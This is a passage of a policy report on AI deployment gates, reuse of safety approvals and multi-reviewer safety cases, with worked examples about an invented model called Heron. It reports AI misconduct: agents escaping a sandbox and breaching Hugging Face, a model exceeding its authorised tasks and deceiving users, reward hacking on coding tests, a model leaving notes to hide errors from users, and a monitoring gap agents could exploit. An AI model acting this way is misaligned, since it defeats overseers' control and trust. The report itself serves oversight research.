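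The invented model Heron illustrates how large this advantage can be. Suppose employees give Heron 40,000 tasks a day and one task in 100,000 ends in a serious failure, such as leaking private data. The developer can expect a failure every two and a half days, or 16 over 40 working days. If it instead released Heron straight to the public, and the public gave it 50 million tasks a day, it could expect 500 failures on the first day.

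A model that shows no failures in internal use may still fail many times a day after public release. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n tasks is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance is 5% when p ≈ 3/n, so a developer that sees no failures can be about 95% confident that the rate is below 3/n. For Heron's 1.6 million internal tasks, that limit is about one in 530,000. At this rate, the public could still experience 94 failures a day. This calculation assumes that monitors notice every failure and that the public uses Heron much as employees do.

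Longer stages also help because some dangers take time to find. Windows Central's *This is a recipe for disaster* relays a Financial Times report from April 2025 that testers had up to six months with GPT-4 and found dangerous capabilities only after two months. Testers reportedly had days with OpenAI's latest models at the time. OpenAI replied that automation had made testing faster. Automated tests can save time on known dangers but are poorly suited to finding dangers nobody thought to test for.

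OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (December 2026) lists monitoring during training and deployment alongside fixed tests and adversarial audits, in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour. Evidence from real use matters more as models get better at recognising tests.

An early stage is also easier to reverse, provided that someone notices the problem in time. OpenAI replayed the recorded activity from the Hugging Face incident through its new monitoring system. Business Today reports that the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their sandbox, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. This is encouraging, but OpenAI built the system after the incident and knew what it needed to catch. The September escape was a harder test, and although the monitors detected it, the procedure for stopping the run failed.

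### Models held at a gate

OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is the best recent evidence that a late gate can stop a commercial product. OpenAI had planned to release the model in October 2026 and add it to ChatGPT and Codex, its coding product, but shelved those plans on 28 September. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes went beyond its authorised tasks without checking with the user. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorisation and reporting what it had done.

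Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* adds that the model had improved in one respect, because it was less likely to become "lazy" on difficult tasks. OpenAI had to weigh that persistence against the risk of unauthorised actions. Customers might well have preferred the more persistent model, though probably not if it did things they had not asked for.

Both reports attribute the decision to internal tests and name no outside reviewer of GPT-6.1 Astra. The UK's AI Security Institute did test the model's predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. Mint reports that the institute found GPT-6 Astra more likely in simulations than two earlier OpenAI models to carry out unauthorised attacks on software suppliers. The GPT-6.1 decision therefore shows that insiders can block a launch when they find a serious problem, but it doesn't show what would happen if they missed one.

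Jain also said that OpenAI sets a particularly high bar for releasing models to users. This suggests a lower bar for internal use, which is hard to justify for this kind of flaw. A model that exceeds its authority could do at least as much damage with access to OpenAI's code and infrastructure as on a customer's laptop.

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced that it would release Claude Mythos Preview only to a handpicked group of technology and cybersecurity companies because it feared the model's hacking abilities. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) describes Anthropic as the first AI company to take that approach with a new model. As with its Risk Reports, Anthropic's policy did not require an outsider to approve the decision. The selected companies could report problems, but they were not independent reviewers. Anthropic had given them a valuable tool that their competitors lacked, so they had some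 reason not to antagonize it.

OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* describes a limited-release programme for thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams that defend critical software. They can use a variant of GPT-5.4 that OpenAI trained to be more permissive about security work. Vetting users replaces some of the model's refusals, so the gate depends heavily on how well OpenAI checks users' identities.

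At the end of November, Dario Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic would, as an experiment, wait 14 days before using each new frontier model internally for research on making models more capable. Delaying this use is sensible because a flawed model could affect its successors. But a waiting period is a gate only if someone must review evidence before it ends.

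Anthropic could fit an outside test into the delay, since METR has tested a model in about two weeks. But Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy does not require one at that point, and the 30-day deadline for an off-cycle analysis could fall well after the research has begun.

### Outsiders usually arrive after internal use has begun

A phased process loses much of its value if independent reviewers appear only at the last stage. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), an Apollo Research report on the lack of governance for internal deployment, focuses on two dangers. A misaligned model used for AI research could escape human control, and a small group could gain great power from systems that nobody outside knew about.

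The events of July 2026 made the first concern much less speculative. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* reports that during limited internal use, the long-running model hacked its way onto the internet and posted its benchmark results on GitHub, a public code-sharing site, although OpenAI had told it to keep them private. A day after disclosing this, OpenAI announced the Hugging Face breach. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, compared such incidents to a new aircraft crashing on bystanders during a test flight. Even when only a small group may use a model, it can harm people outside that group.

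Other dangers would be harder to notice. Researchers often work with versions that lack the usual refusals, which a malicious employee or an intruder could misuse. A model that writes research code could also fudge results or steer staff towards dead ends. It would have many opportunities, since Transformer reports that Claude was writing more than 80% of Anthropic's internal code by June 2026. A review before general release might come too late to find such sabotage, because the model could already have influenced the tests or its successor.

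The Future of Life Institute therefore recommended that OpenAI assess the risks of internal deployment before broad internal use. OpenAI's November process promises a review at that point, but its legal framework states only that risk assessment "may take place" throughout a model's life. The guidelines on safety cases that OpenAI published in September cover reinforcement learning but exclude both internal and external deployment, as The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes.

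Embedded assessors have begun reviewing the early stages, but their coverage is incomplete. Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026) reports that Apollo's access covers only the models, periods and questions it has agreed with OpenAI. Employees can receive a model without any assessor's approval. When California sued OpenAI in November, the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, described the Hugging Face breach as one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control, according to ITPro. A lawsuit can punish a company for a bad decision to deploy a model internally, but only after the harm has occurred.

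### Why later gates are harder to close

Each approval also gives more people a reason to oppose a reversal. If Heron's developer finds a problem during research and stops, a few teams lose some work. By the end of the limited release, 40 companies may have rebuilt their software around Heron, and the sales team may have promised it to 400 more. Stopping at that point would hurt the developer and its customers far more, even if the evidence were the same as it was during research.

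A developer can reduce this pressure by deciding beforehand what would stop the next step. For example, it could commit to ending Heron's limited release if monitors find one confirmed case of data theft, and state this in customer contracts. OpenAI's framework comes closest to this with its "indicative thresholds", which are test scores chosen in advance to show that a model may have reached a dangerous level. Reaching a threshold starts an investigation but does not settle the result, because the advisory group then weighs all the evidence. That flexibility is reasonable when a test is faulty, but it also makes it easier for a company under pressure to explain away a result it dislikes.

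Competition adds to the pressure. The framework lets OpenAI lower its safeguards if a rival releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable protection. OpenAI must then acknowledge the change publicly, conclude that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and remain more protective than the rival. These conditions are stricter than a simple exemption, but OpenAI itself would judge the effect on risk, which is the most important of them.

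### What selected users cannot show

Heron's 40 vetted companies might use it for two months without anyone trying to make a pathogen. That would provide almost no evidence about its biology filters, because the developer chose companies it did not expect to try. The rule-of-three calculation fails here, since the number of ordinary tasks is irrelevant if none of them is an attack. Evidence from selected users is much more useful for finding accidents, such as an agent deleting files, because those can happen to honest people.

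The version in the limited release may also differ from the public one. OpenAI's vetted security users have a version of GPT-5.4 with fewer restrictions, so their experience can't show whether the public version's refusals work. Before general release, a developer would need to have outsiders try to break the final version. In Heron's original process, the outside evaluator tests the model only before the limited release. Moving that test to just before the general release would cover the finished filters, but nobody from outside would have seen Heron before the 40 companies got it. The developer needs an outside review at both points, although the second could concentrate on the filters and whatever had changed.

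### The trial that bypassed a joint board

OpenAI once shared a deployment gate with Microsoft, its largest investor. In October 2023, OpenAI described a joint Deployment Safety Board that approved decisions by either company to deploy models above a certain capability threshold. GPT-4 was the first model above that threshold. The board did not decide whether to train models.

The New York Times reported in 2024 that Microsoft had tested an early version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India in 2022 without the board's approval. Microsoft at first denied this and later confirmed it. The trial probably went ahead without approval because it was small. People who see a test as preparation for launch may not think of it as a deployment, even though real users are already receiving the model's answers.

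OpenAI's current process covers more than the old arrangement did, since it has gates for research and internal use. The Preparedness Framework also applies to significant changes in how the company deploys an existing model. The old arrangement was stronger in one respect, because approval involved people from two companies, even if both wanted to sell the product. Control Room would now block an unapproved agent job on OpenAI's research systems, but it cannot block a trial that a partner runs on its own machines.

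## Reusing an earlier approval for a similar model

Many models that reach a gate differ only slightly from one that has already passed it. The developer may then rely on the earlier approval and skip some or all of the new review. This saves the most effort on work that needs people, such as trials of whether a model helps novices with dangerous laboratory tasks. How safe this is depends on which earlier model the developer uses for comparison and how it decides that the two are alike.

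### Which model to compare with

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) required a new full assessment when a model was "notably more capable" than the last fully assessed model. A model met this standard if it had either a fourfold rise in *effective compute* or six months' worth of fine-tuning and similar improvements. A fourfold rise in effective compute means that the new model performs as well as the older one would have if trained with four times as much computation. Anthropic counted the other improvements in months because it had no good way to measure them. The Responsible Scaling Officer could also order a full assessment of a model that met neither condition.

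Suppose Heron's developer adopts the fourfold rule, fully assesses Heron, and then releases four successors, each with three times the effective compute of the one before.

| Model | Effective compute (Heron = 1) | Rise since the last fully assessed model | Rise since the previous model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heron | 1 | Fully assessed | – |
| Successor 1 | 3 | 3 times: no review | 3 times: no review |
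| Successor 2 | 9 | 9 times: full review | 3 times: no review |
| Successor 3 | 27 | 3 times: no review | 3 times: no review |
| Successor 4 | 81 | 9 times: full review | 3 times: no review |

If the developer measures from the last fully assessed model, as Anthropic did, every second successor gets a full review. If it measures from the previous release, no successor gets one, and after ten releases the newest model would have 59,049 times Heron's effective compute and still rely on Heron's approval. The six-month condition would not prevent this if the developer released a model every six weeks and restarted the clock each time.

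Even Anthropic's version of the rule doesn't account for how close a model is to a threshold. If Heron tested just below the threshold for biological weapons, a threefold rise could take its successor past that threshold without triggering a review. The forecasts staff made during each full assessment partly covered this risk. When a model was just below a threshold, the Responsible Scaling Officer could also limit further training to less than the usual fourfold increase until stronger protections were in place.

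### Claude Opus 4.1

Anthropic used this exemption in August 2025 for Claude Opus 4.1, less than three months after releasing Claude Opus 4. According to its *System Card Addendum* (2025), the new model met neither condition. In *Opus 4.1 Is An Incremental Improvement*, thezvi pointed out that this made the policy's whole testing process optional.

Anthropic ran automated tests anyway, but no trials with human participants and no expert red-teaming, in which specialists try to draw out dangerous behaviour. It also did not ask its government partners to test the model before release. It relied on third parties' assessments of Opus 4 for outside evidence on the most serious risks.

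The automated tests broadly supported the claim that the models were similar. Opus 4.1 solved 18 of 35 hacking challenges and Opus 4 solved 16, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Opus 4.1 was better than Opus 4 at refusing harmful requests.

Averaged over six measures, both models engaged in reward hacking, which means exploiting a loophole to complete a task without really solving it, about 18% of the time. But with Opus 4.1, the rate rose from 9% to 12% on coding problems that tempt a model to cheat and fell from 15% to 10% in one training environment. Anthropic concluded that Opus 4.1 might be somewhat more likely to cheat in real use, which the averages alone would not have shown.

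The addendum also corrected an error in the earlier assessment. Anthropic had reported that Opus 4 cheated on 5% of impossible coding tasks when told not to, but the correct figure was 19%. Anthropic (2025) later corrected the original system card too. When a developer reuses an approval, any errors in it carry over, and skipping new tests gives the developer less reason to recheck the old results.

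### The EU's test of similarity

Europe has a more detailed rule in its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission published in July 2025. Signing the code is voluntary, but the Commission has confirmed that developers can use it to show compliance with the EU's AI Act. Covington's *AI Office Publishes Final Version of the Code of Practice* (2025) notes that the authorities promised leniency until 2 August 2026 to signatories that had not yet fully implemented the code. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the part that covers the most advanced models.

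Under the Code, a developer can treat a new model as "similarly safe or safer" compared with a *safe reference model*. The developer makes this comparison separately for each large-scale risk, so a model may count as similarly safe for biological weapons but not for hacking.

A reference model must normally have completed the Code's full risk assessment with an acceptable result, and the EU's AI Office must have received a report on it. The developer must also know the model well, which the Code assumes if the developer built it, and must have no other reasonable grounds to think the risks are unacceptable.

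As an exception, models that were on the market before the Code appeared can be references without having gone through the full assessment. The Code's drafters named OpenAI's o3, Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as examples of the most advanced models at the time, and all three could be references. This loophole matters less as time passes, because a new frontier model will score well above them and so cannot qualify as similar.

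The new model must then meet three conditions:

| Subject | What the developer must establish | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Ways to cause harm | It can foresee no materially different scenario for the new model | The developer's own staff think up the scenarios |
| Test scores | On quick tests of general and dangerous abilities, the new model scores no higher, apart from negligible differences or minor increases that do not materially raise the risk | Minor increases can add up over several releases |
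| Other differences | It knows of no difference in abilities, tendencies or safeguards that could foreseeably raise the risk materially | A developer that does not look for a difference will not know of one |

The weakness in the last row is probably the most serious. A developer must test the new model's abilities, but it need not test for tendencies such as deception or cheating if it knows of no worrying difference from the earlier model. Anthropic learned of the change in Opus 4.1's cheating only because it ran tests that its policy had made optional. The Code calls for a safety margin wide enough to cover such uncertainty, but it does not define how wide.

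Small increases could add up if a model approved for its similarity can become the reference for the next one. The Code does not expressly forbid this, but if a reference loses its status and the developer has no substitute, the developer must complete the parts of the full assessment that it skipped for the similar model. This implies that a similar model has not completed the full assessment and so cannot itself be a reference. The AI Office should confirm this reading, since the opposite one would allow the same drift as Heron's threefold rises. The European Commission's *General FAQ* states that the office may issue guidance on the Code's concepts and will review the Code at least every two years.

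A model that counts as similar needs no outside evaluation before release, and the developer does not have to give outside evaluators free access to it afterwards or publish a summary of its report. The developer must still identify the model's risks, run the quick tests, and explain to the AI Office why the model meets the conditions.

*The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, gives the example of a developer that trains Opus, Sonnet and Haiku, Anthropic's large, medium and small models, at the same time. If the developer shows that Opus is safe and applies similar safeguards to the other two, most of its work will concern Opus. This is a good use of the rule because skilled evaluators are scarce, and it leaves them more time for the largest model.

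### When outsiders must test a model

For models that do not count as similar, the Code requires qualified outside evaluators to test each large-scale risk, in addition to the developer's own tests. These evaluators must not depend on the developer financially, operationally or through its management. They must also get enough time, and the Code suggests at least 20 business days for most risks and methods. METR and SecureBio each had less time than that for the OpenAI models they tested.

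The only other exemption is for a developer that cannot find a qualified evaluator. It must have started looking early, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, and must allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risks are acceptable.

While the Code was being drafted, the *Position Statement* from interface, a European think tank, argued that a failed four-week search for evaluators should be the only ground for an exemption. Interface wanted new evaluators to be certain of demand for their work. The final Code includes an exemption much like this one, but adds similarity as a second ground. Failed searches should become rarer as more evaluators enter the market, but claims of similarity probably won't, because developers routinely sell cheaper or slightly improved versions of their large models.

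### OpenAI's rules for updating a report

A developer also reuses an approval when it changes a model but keeps relying on the old assessment. The Code therefore requires an updated report whenever there are reasonable grounds to think the case for accepting a model's risks has been materially undermined. Possible grounds include further training, new tools, more computing power for each answer, a change in how people use the model, and a serious incident or near miss involving it or a similar model. If a deliberate change triggers an update, the developer must finish the new assessment and the updated report before releasing the change.

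OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, from May 2026, applies these rules in its own words. The differences are small but mostly give OpenAI more room.

| Subject | EU Code | OpenAI's framework |
|---|---|---|
| Every six months, for the most capable models | Send the AI Office an updated report | Decide whether to update the report |
| No update if the model is unchanged | Its capabilities, tendencies and means of acting are the same | Its capabilities have not "materially" changed |
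| No update if a replacement is coming | A more capable model will be on the market in less than a month | OpenAI plans to release one in less than a month |
| No update if the model is similar to a reference | It must be similar for every identified risk | It refers to the Code's test |
| Lighter tests between full assessments | At trigger points chosen and justified in advance | "From time to time", for example when it releases an updated model or suspects a material change in risk |
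| Outside evaluators | Required unless an exemption applies | OpenAI "may" use them |

The second row matters most. Suppose OpenAI connects an existing model to a company's payment system without retraining it. Its capabilities are the same, but it can now move money. The Code's exception would not apply because the model's means of acting have changed, but OpenAI's exception might. OpenAI has a separate rule to update the report if a new use or integration materially increases risk, which would probably cover this case. However, that rule works only if someone at OpenAI notices the increase, whereas a six-monthly update is meant to catch increases that nobody has noticed.

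Developers can also shelve a planned model, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra. If OpenAI had put off a report on an older model because a better one was weeks away, the older model would have stayed on sale with an outdated report. A developer that delays a report for this reason should therefore have to write the update as soon as the replacement is delayed.

OpenAI's public framework summarizes a longer document, which may be stricter. The framework also treats a one-time test result as a lower bound on what a model can do in real use. This is prudent, but it weakens claims that two models are similar, because those claims often compare two such results. Two models with equal scores may differ in abilities that neither test revealed.

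### Same scores, different risk

Heron's developer could raise the danger considerably without changing any test score by letting Heron work alone for a day instead of an hour. If Heron takes an unauthorised action once in every 1,000 hours of work, a one-hour task has a 0.1% chance of including one, and a 24-hour task has a 2.4% chance (1 − 0.999²⁴). The real increase could be larger, because a longer task also gives a model time to try several ways around an obstacle. Long-running models can also fail in ways that existing tests miss, as OpenAI found with its own in July 2026.

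A change in who uses the model can matter even more. If one person in a million would try to make a pathogen with Heron's help, the developer should expect 0.02 such people among the 40 vetted companies' 20,000 employees, but 50 among 50 million members of the public.

Changes in training are harder to judge from outside. The developer trained Heron Mini on Heron's outputs, which might pass on Heron's skill at biology better than its habit of refusing dangerous requests. In that case, a biology test would show that Mini is no more skilled than Heron, but not that it is easier to misuse. Before relying on Heron's approval, the developer would need to repeat the attempts to break the safeguards, even if it skipped the biology trials.

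### Claude Opus 5 and its stronger relative

Anthropic's 2026 releases show how much can depend on judging whether models are similar. Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.8 did not advance its capability frontier beyond Mythos Preview, and its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 concluded that Sonnet 5 did not advance the frontier beyond the company's larger models. Comparing a new model with the strongest existing one, rather than its predecessor in the same product line, avoids the worst of the drift in the threefold example.

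The most debatable case is Claude Opus 5, released on 24 July. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 compares it mainly with Mythos 5 and Fable 5, two versions of a model that Anthropic had called its most capable yet. Anthropic offered Mythos 5, with some safeguards lifted, only to a few trusted partners, and released Fable 5, with additional safeguards, to the public.

Anthropic ran only automated tests for biological and chemical risks on Opus 5, with no expert red-teaming or human trials, because it judged that the model did not go beyond Mythos 5. But Opus 5 did about as well as Mythos 5 on those tests, and sometimes slightly better. It scored 0.59 on a virology test that includes images, compared with 0.56 for Mythos 5 and an average of 0.22 for human experts.

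Anthropic nevertheless ranked Mythos 5 higher in biology, partly because of a small experiment. Each model had 24 hours and a budget of $10,000 to plan the design of 30 proteins that would bind to one muscle-regulating protein but not to its near-identical relative. Mythos 5 delivered all 30. An early version of Opus 5 produced 17 designs in one run, after dropping part of the goal, and none in another. It kept getting stuck checking its own work.

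Three runs are little evidence, and Anthropic acknowledged that it had not done these experiments at scale. A skilled user might also be able to stop the model from checking itself endlessly. Expert red-teamers could have tried this, so Anthropic skipped the human tests partly because of a conclusion that those tests might have overturned. The conclusion may still be right, and Thezvi, in *Claude Opus 5*, broadly accepts that the model falls short of Mythos 5 in hacking and biology, in part because Anthropic avoided the relevant training.

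*Claude Debuts Another Opus*, from DeepLearning.AI, reports that Fable 5 hands questions about biology and chemistry to another model, while Opus 5 answers them itself because Anthropic considers it less dangerous. Opus 5 does have other protections, including filters that check conversations as they happen. But the same judgement justified both less testing and a weaker restriction for a model that anyone can use, so an error in that judgement would affect the restriction as well as the tests.

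The case was better for hacking, where Anthropic could measure a difference. In one set of tests, Opus 5 produced 99 complete attacks, compared with 132 for Mythos 5 and two for Opus 4.8. The UK's AI Security Institute also tested Opus 5's hacking ability and alignment. In biology, Dyno Therapeutics graded Opus 5's work on one of the automated tests, but no outside experts tried to get dangerous help from the model.

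A developer could fill this gap without repeating the whole review. It could give an outside reviewer the list of changes since the reference model and let them rerun the quick tests, try a few of their own, and demand a full review if they are not convinced. This might take days instead of weeks. It would also let someone who does not gain from skipping the other reviews decide whether to skip them.

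### Assuming that a model has crossed a threshold

A developer can assume that a model is dangerous instead of testing whether it is. Anthropic could not say with full confidence whether Opus 5 would significantly help someone with basic technical training make a known biological or chemical weapon, so it assumed the model would and applied the matching protections, as it had for earlier models. When the protections are already in place, Anthropic considers the exact answer less important and may discuss it in less detail. OpenAI has also treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule out that they had.

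This shortcut is much safer than assuming similarity, because a mistake leads to unnecessary protection instead of too little. It also lets evaluators skip a question that no longer affects the decision and spend the time attacking the safeguards, since the case for release now depends mostly on them. They should repeat these attacks for each model, because a more capable one can do more harm when a filter fails.

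The assumption also doesn't settle whether the model has crossed the next threshold. Anthropic's next biology threshold concerns new weapons, not just known ones, and a developer is unlikely to assume that a model has crossed it if the required protections would delay a release. Testing matters most for this threshold, where Anthropic relied on the comparison with Mythos 5.

The definition of that threshold has also changed. *Claude Opus 4.8*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, objects that version 3.3 of Anthropic's policy made it harder to reach. Previously, a model crossed the threshold if it could significantly help people make such weapons. Now it must be able to replace the scarce experts they would otherwise need. If a developer moves a threshold between two releases, finding both models below it does not show that they are equally safe. A developer that then reuses an approval should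 also apply the new definition to the old model and publish both results.

### When the reference model loses its standing

An approval can become unreliable even if the model and its benchmark scores stay the same. Anthropic's system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 attributes part of its risk assessment to greater uncertainty after recent disclosures of how models had behaved in cybersecurity tests. Weeks earlier, Anthropic had called Opus 5's alignment risk very low, partly because it had reached the same conclusion about Fable 5. A developer that becomes less sure about a reference model should also be less sure about every model it approved by comparison.

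If a reference model loses its status, the Code gives the developer six months to find another reference or complete the reviews it skipped. That is a long time if the reference lost its status because it turned out to be dangerous. The duty to update a report after an incident involving a similar model should prompt faster action, although the Code sets no deadline beyond "a reasonable amount of time". The developer also needs a record of which approvals depend on which reference, so that it can quickly identify the models to check again.

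## Putting the evidence in one safety case while keeping the reviewers separate

A developer that reuses approvals needs to know what each one depends on. It can record this in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The British nuclear industry formally introduced the method in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), and carmakers, hospitals and others have since adopted it. For an AI developer, the advantage is that one document can serve several gates while different people still review different parts.

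### The parts of a safety case

A safety case begins with a top claim, which should name the system, its use and the level of risk. Several subclaims support the top claim, and each comes with evidence and an explanation of why that evidence is good enough. The safety case also lists its assumptions and any *defeaters*, which are reasons the argument might fail.

Google DeepMind published a case like this for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. The top claim was that the model could not cause severe harm by covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. This follows from two subclaims. The first was that a model would need both stealth equal to that of the most skilled humans and basic situational awareness, meaning an ability to work out and use the facts of its own situation. The second was that Gemini lacked at least one of these abilities.

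Six outside reviewers examined this argument for one day a week over three months. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind’s Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues, 2026) reports that they judged DeepMind's tests to give only weak support for the claim that Gemini would lack these abilities in real use. They also found a counterexample to the other subclaim, that severe harm requires stealth. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million computers without any stealth. If severe harm doesn't require stealth, even perfect tests of stealth cannot establish the top claim.

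The reviewers also could not tell which decision the safety case was meant to support. DeepMind wrote that it applied to "internal deployment", which might mean one research team or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. They also couldn't tell whether anyone had used the case to decide on releasing Gemini or whether it was a research exercise. A safety case can serve as evidence at an approval gate only if it states which gate it is for.

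A top claim that needs every subclaim to be true is less certain than any one of them. If a case rests on four subclaims and reviewers are 95% confident in each, their confidence in the top claim should be about 81% if the possible errors are unrelated (0.95⁴), and could be as low as 80% (1 − 4 × 0.05). To guarantee 95% confidence overall, they would need 98.75% confidence in each. The overall argument may therefore be too weak even when each of four reviewers is fairly sure of their own subclaim.

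### One case for four gates

Heron's developer could write one safety case and extend it at each gate.

| Gate | Top claim at this point | What staff add to the case |
|---|---|---|
| Continue training | A stronger Heron will stay inside the training systems | Security claim; a forecast of Heron's abilities |
| Internal deployment | 2,000 employees can use Heron without serious harm | Alignment claim; a trial of the monitoring |
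| Limited release | 40 vetted companies can use it without serious harm | Capability claim, with full tests; safeguards claim for known users |
| General release | Anyone can use it without serious harm | Safeguards claim for determined attackers; the record of earlier use |

Feakins and colleagues support this kind of continuity. They criticise AI safety researchers for concentrating on safety cases that developers write after finishing a model, arguing that it is safe because tests found nothing wrong. Engineers consider an aircraft engine safe because of decisions they made throughout its design, and testing is only one part of the argument. They also object to proposals for a separate case at each stage, because this can hide how a training choice affects a later release.

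A shared case also makes it easier to see which approvals a change affects, provided that each claim lists its assumptions.

| Assumption | Claims that depend on it | A change that would reopen them |
|---|---|---|
| Heron did its best in the tests | Capability | Signs that it recognises tests and holds back |
| Heron works for at most an hour before a person checks on it | Capability, alignment | The developer offers 24-hour tasks |
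| The weights stay on the developer's own machines | Security, safeguards | A partner hosts a copy |
| The public gets the same filters that reviewers tested | Safeguards | An engineer updates the filters |

If the developer decides during the limited release to offer 24-hour tasks, the capability and alignment claims lose their approval, and Heron cannot pass the next gate until their reviewers have reassessed them. The security review remains valid and doesn't need to be repeated. OpenAI did something similar when it paused staff access to its long-running model, then improved the model's alignment and began monitoring whole sequences of actions before restoring limited access.

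This arrangement works only if somebody notices when an assumption no longer holds, so any employee should be able to flag one. Only the reviewer of the affected claim should be able to clear the flag.

### Four claims and four reviewers

Each claim in Heron's case needs its own reviewer, who may use some shared material but must also do some original testing.

| Claim | Reviewer | Evidence the reviewer may share | Work the reviewer must do alone |
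|---|---|---|---|
| Capability: Heron might help a novice make a known pathogen, but could not help an expert make a new one | An outside evaluator | Transcripts of the developer's tests | Try to get the best possible performance from a version without refusals |
| Safeguards: the filters stop a determined novice from getting that help | A different outside team | Reports of earlier attacks on the filters | Attack the final filters |
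| Security: nobody can steal the weights, and Heron cannot copy itself out | A security firm that reports to the board | The list of machines and accounts | Try to break in |
| Alignment: Heron does not covertly work against its instructions | An embedded assessor | Training and monitoring records | Search a random sample of raw records; run tests that the developer has not seen |

The reviewers may share records of what happened, such as transcripts, but should not rely on other people's judgements of those records, such as scores. Otherwise a single faulty grading rule could mislead them all. Before using any shared scores, each reviewer could regrade 100 randomly chosen transcripts by hand. If the rule misgrades 5% of transcripts, the sample has a 99.4% chance of including at least one error (1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰). If it misgrades 1%, the chance is 63%.

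The alignment reviewer also needs to run tests, because regrading cannot reveal that a record is missing. CNA reported that METR and Redwood Research examined OpenAI's internal monitoring and found a flaw that agents could have used to keep hundreds of actions from being monitored. Someone who read only the monitoring records would have seen no sign of those actions.

Each reviewer then records a verdict of "supported", "supported on conditions" or "not supported" before seeing the others'. Each also records the best argument against their verdict and the evidence that would change their mind. The reviewers file these records where nobody can edit them, and only then meet. They may change their verdicts after the discussion, but the originals stay in the record. Barrett and colleagues recommend much the same order, with individual assessment before group discussion, because it produced a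 wider range of ideas and reduced groupthink.

The meeting is still necessary because some findings affect other people's claims. If the alignment reviewer finds that Heron deliberately underperforms in tests, the capability reviewer's results may be worthless.

The chief executive can refuse to release a model that all four reviewers support, but cannot release one while any claim is "not supported". The developer can fix the problem and resubmit the claim, or appeal to the board's safety committee, which appoints a fifth reviewer from outside the company. The committee decides the appeal and publishes its reasons and any dissent.

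Appeals can reduce wrongful rejections, but they can also let more flawed claims through. As before, four independent reviewers who each wrongly reject 10% of sound claims would hold back 34% of acceptable models. If an equally fallible and independent fifth reviewer could simply overrule them, that would fall to 4%. But if each reviewer catches only 80% of flawed claims, and the developer appeals every rejection, the share of flawed claims that stay blocked would fall from 80% to 64%. The committee should therefore overturn a rejection only when new evidence answers the objection, not merely because another expert is less worried.

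### Does the design keep all six properties?

The design keeps four separate questions because a good result on capability cannot make up for a bad one on safeguards. Reviewers collect some of their own evidence, can stop a release, and record their views before anyone can persuade them otherwise. Heron's original process had only one outside evaluator, so the shared case would increase outside review while reducing the number of documents.

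Timing is the hardest property to keep. A verdict from March still looks valid in June if it sits in the same document as newer ones, so each verdict needs a date, a model version and expiry conditions like those Brundage and colleagues want for audits. Reviewers also need enough time. Barrett and colleagues spent about four person-months on one round of comments on one narrow case. Six people working full time could do that in about three weeks, half of the developer's six-week release cycle. The reviewers would have to start during training and update their work as Heron changed, and the developer would sometimes have to wait for them.

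### OpenAI's training cases and Apollo's four claims

OpenAI already uses part of this design. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* reports that the company's September 2026 guidelines for training runs call for a single safety case reviewed by several senior managers, each with a veto. They include the research lead or a vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist. The guidelines also make the managers in charge of a run accountable for its safety case, including in their performance reviews.

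Three vetoes are better than one, but all three belong to employees who read the same document, and the research lead presumably wants the run to go ahead. thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, would also give vetoes to the board and technical staff so that one level of management does not hold all the power. Giving an outsider a veto would add more independence. The guidelines do call for dissents in the form of *pre-mortems*, in which people imagine that a plan has failed and explain why.

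OpenAI calls a full safety case an "aspirational north star", because each new level of AI ability adds complexity that makes it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power. Its current safety cases may therefore fall well short of the full method, and reviewers should not give a document extra credit for being called a safety case.

Apollo Research's work inside OpenAI is closer to a review of separate claims. Thezvi quotes the four that Apollo is assessing:

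1. Training did not incentivise subversion.
2. Strong evaluations and red-teaming do not elicit subversion.
3. Models have not attempted subversion during internal use.
4. Reasoning behind subversion would be detectable.

Subversion here means working covertly against the developer's intentions. Two years earlier, Apollo's staff and researchers from several other organisations had sketched a safety case against this danger in *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues, 2024). OpenAI describes the new assessments as complementing its own safety cases.

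The claims use different evidence, which is a strength. Apollo can check the first against training records, the second by testing models, and the third against records of employees' use. There is already some evidence against the first claim. UA.News reports that during training, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving instructions for future versions of itself to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users.

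But the second and third claims depend heavily on the fourth, about detection. If a model can plan subversion without leaving signs in its reasoning, clean tests and records show only that nobody noticed anything. The detection claim in turn assumes that training has not taught the model to conceal its reasoning. Under OpenAI's guidelines, according to The Indian Express, automated graders should not see a model's step-by-step reasoning, since the model could otherwise learn to hide what they penalise. If Apollo found that a grader had seen this reasoning by mistake, it would need to reopen the detection claim and then the two that rely on it.

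Apollo will publish one report on training incentives and another on the remaining claims, but OpenAI does not have to wait for either before deploying a model.

### Who approves Google's safety cases
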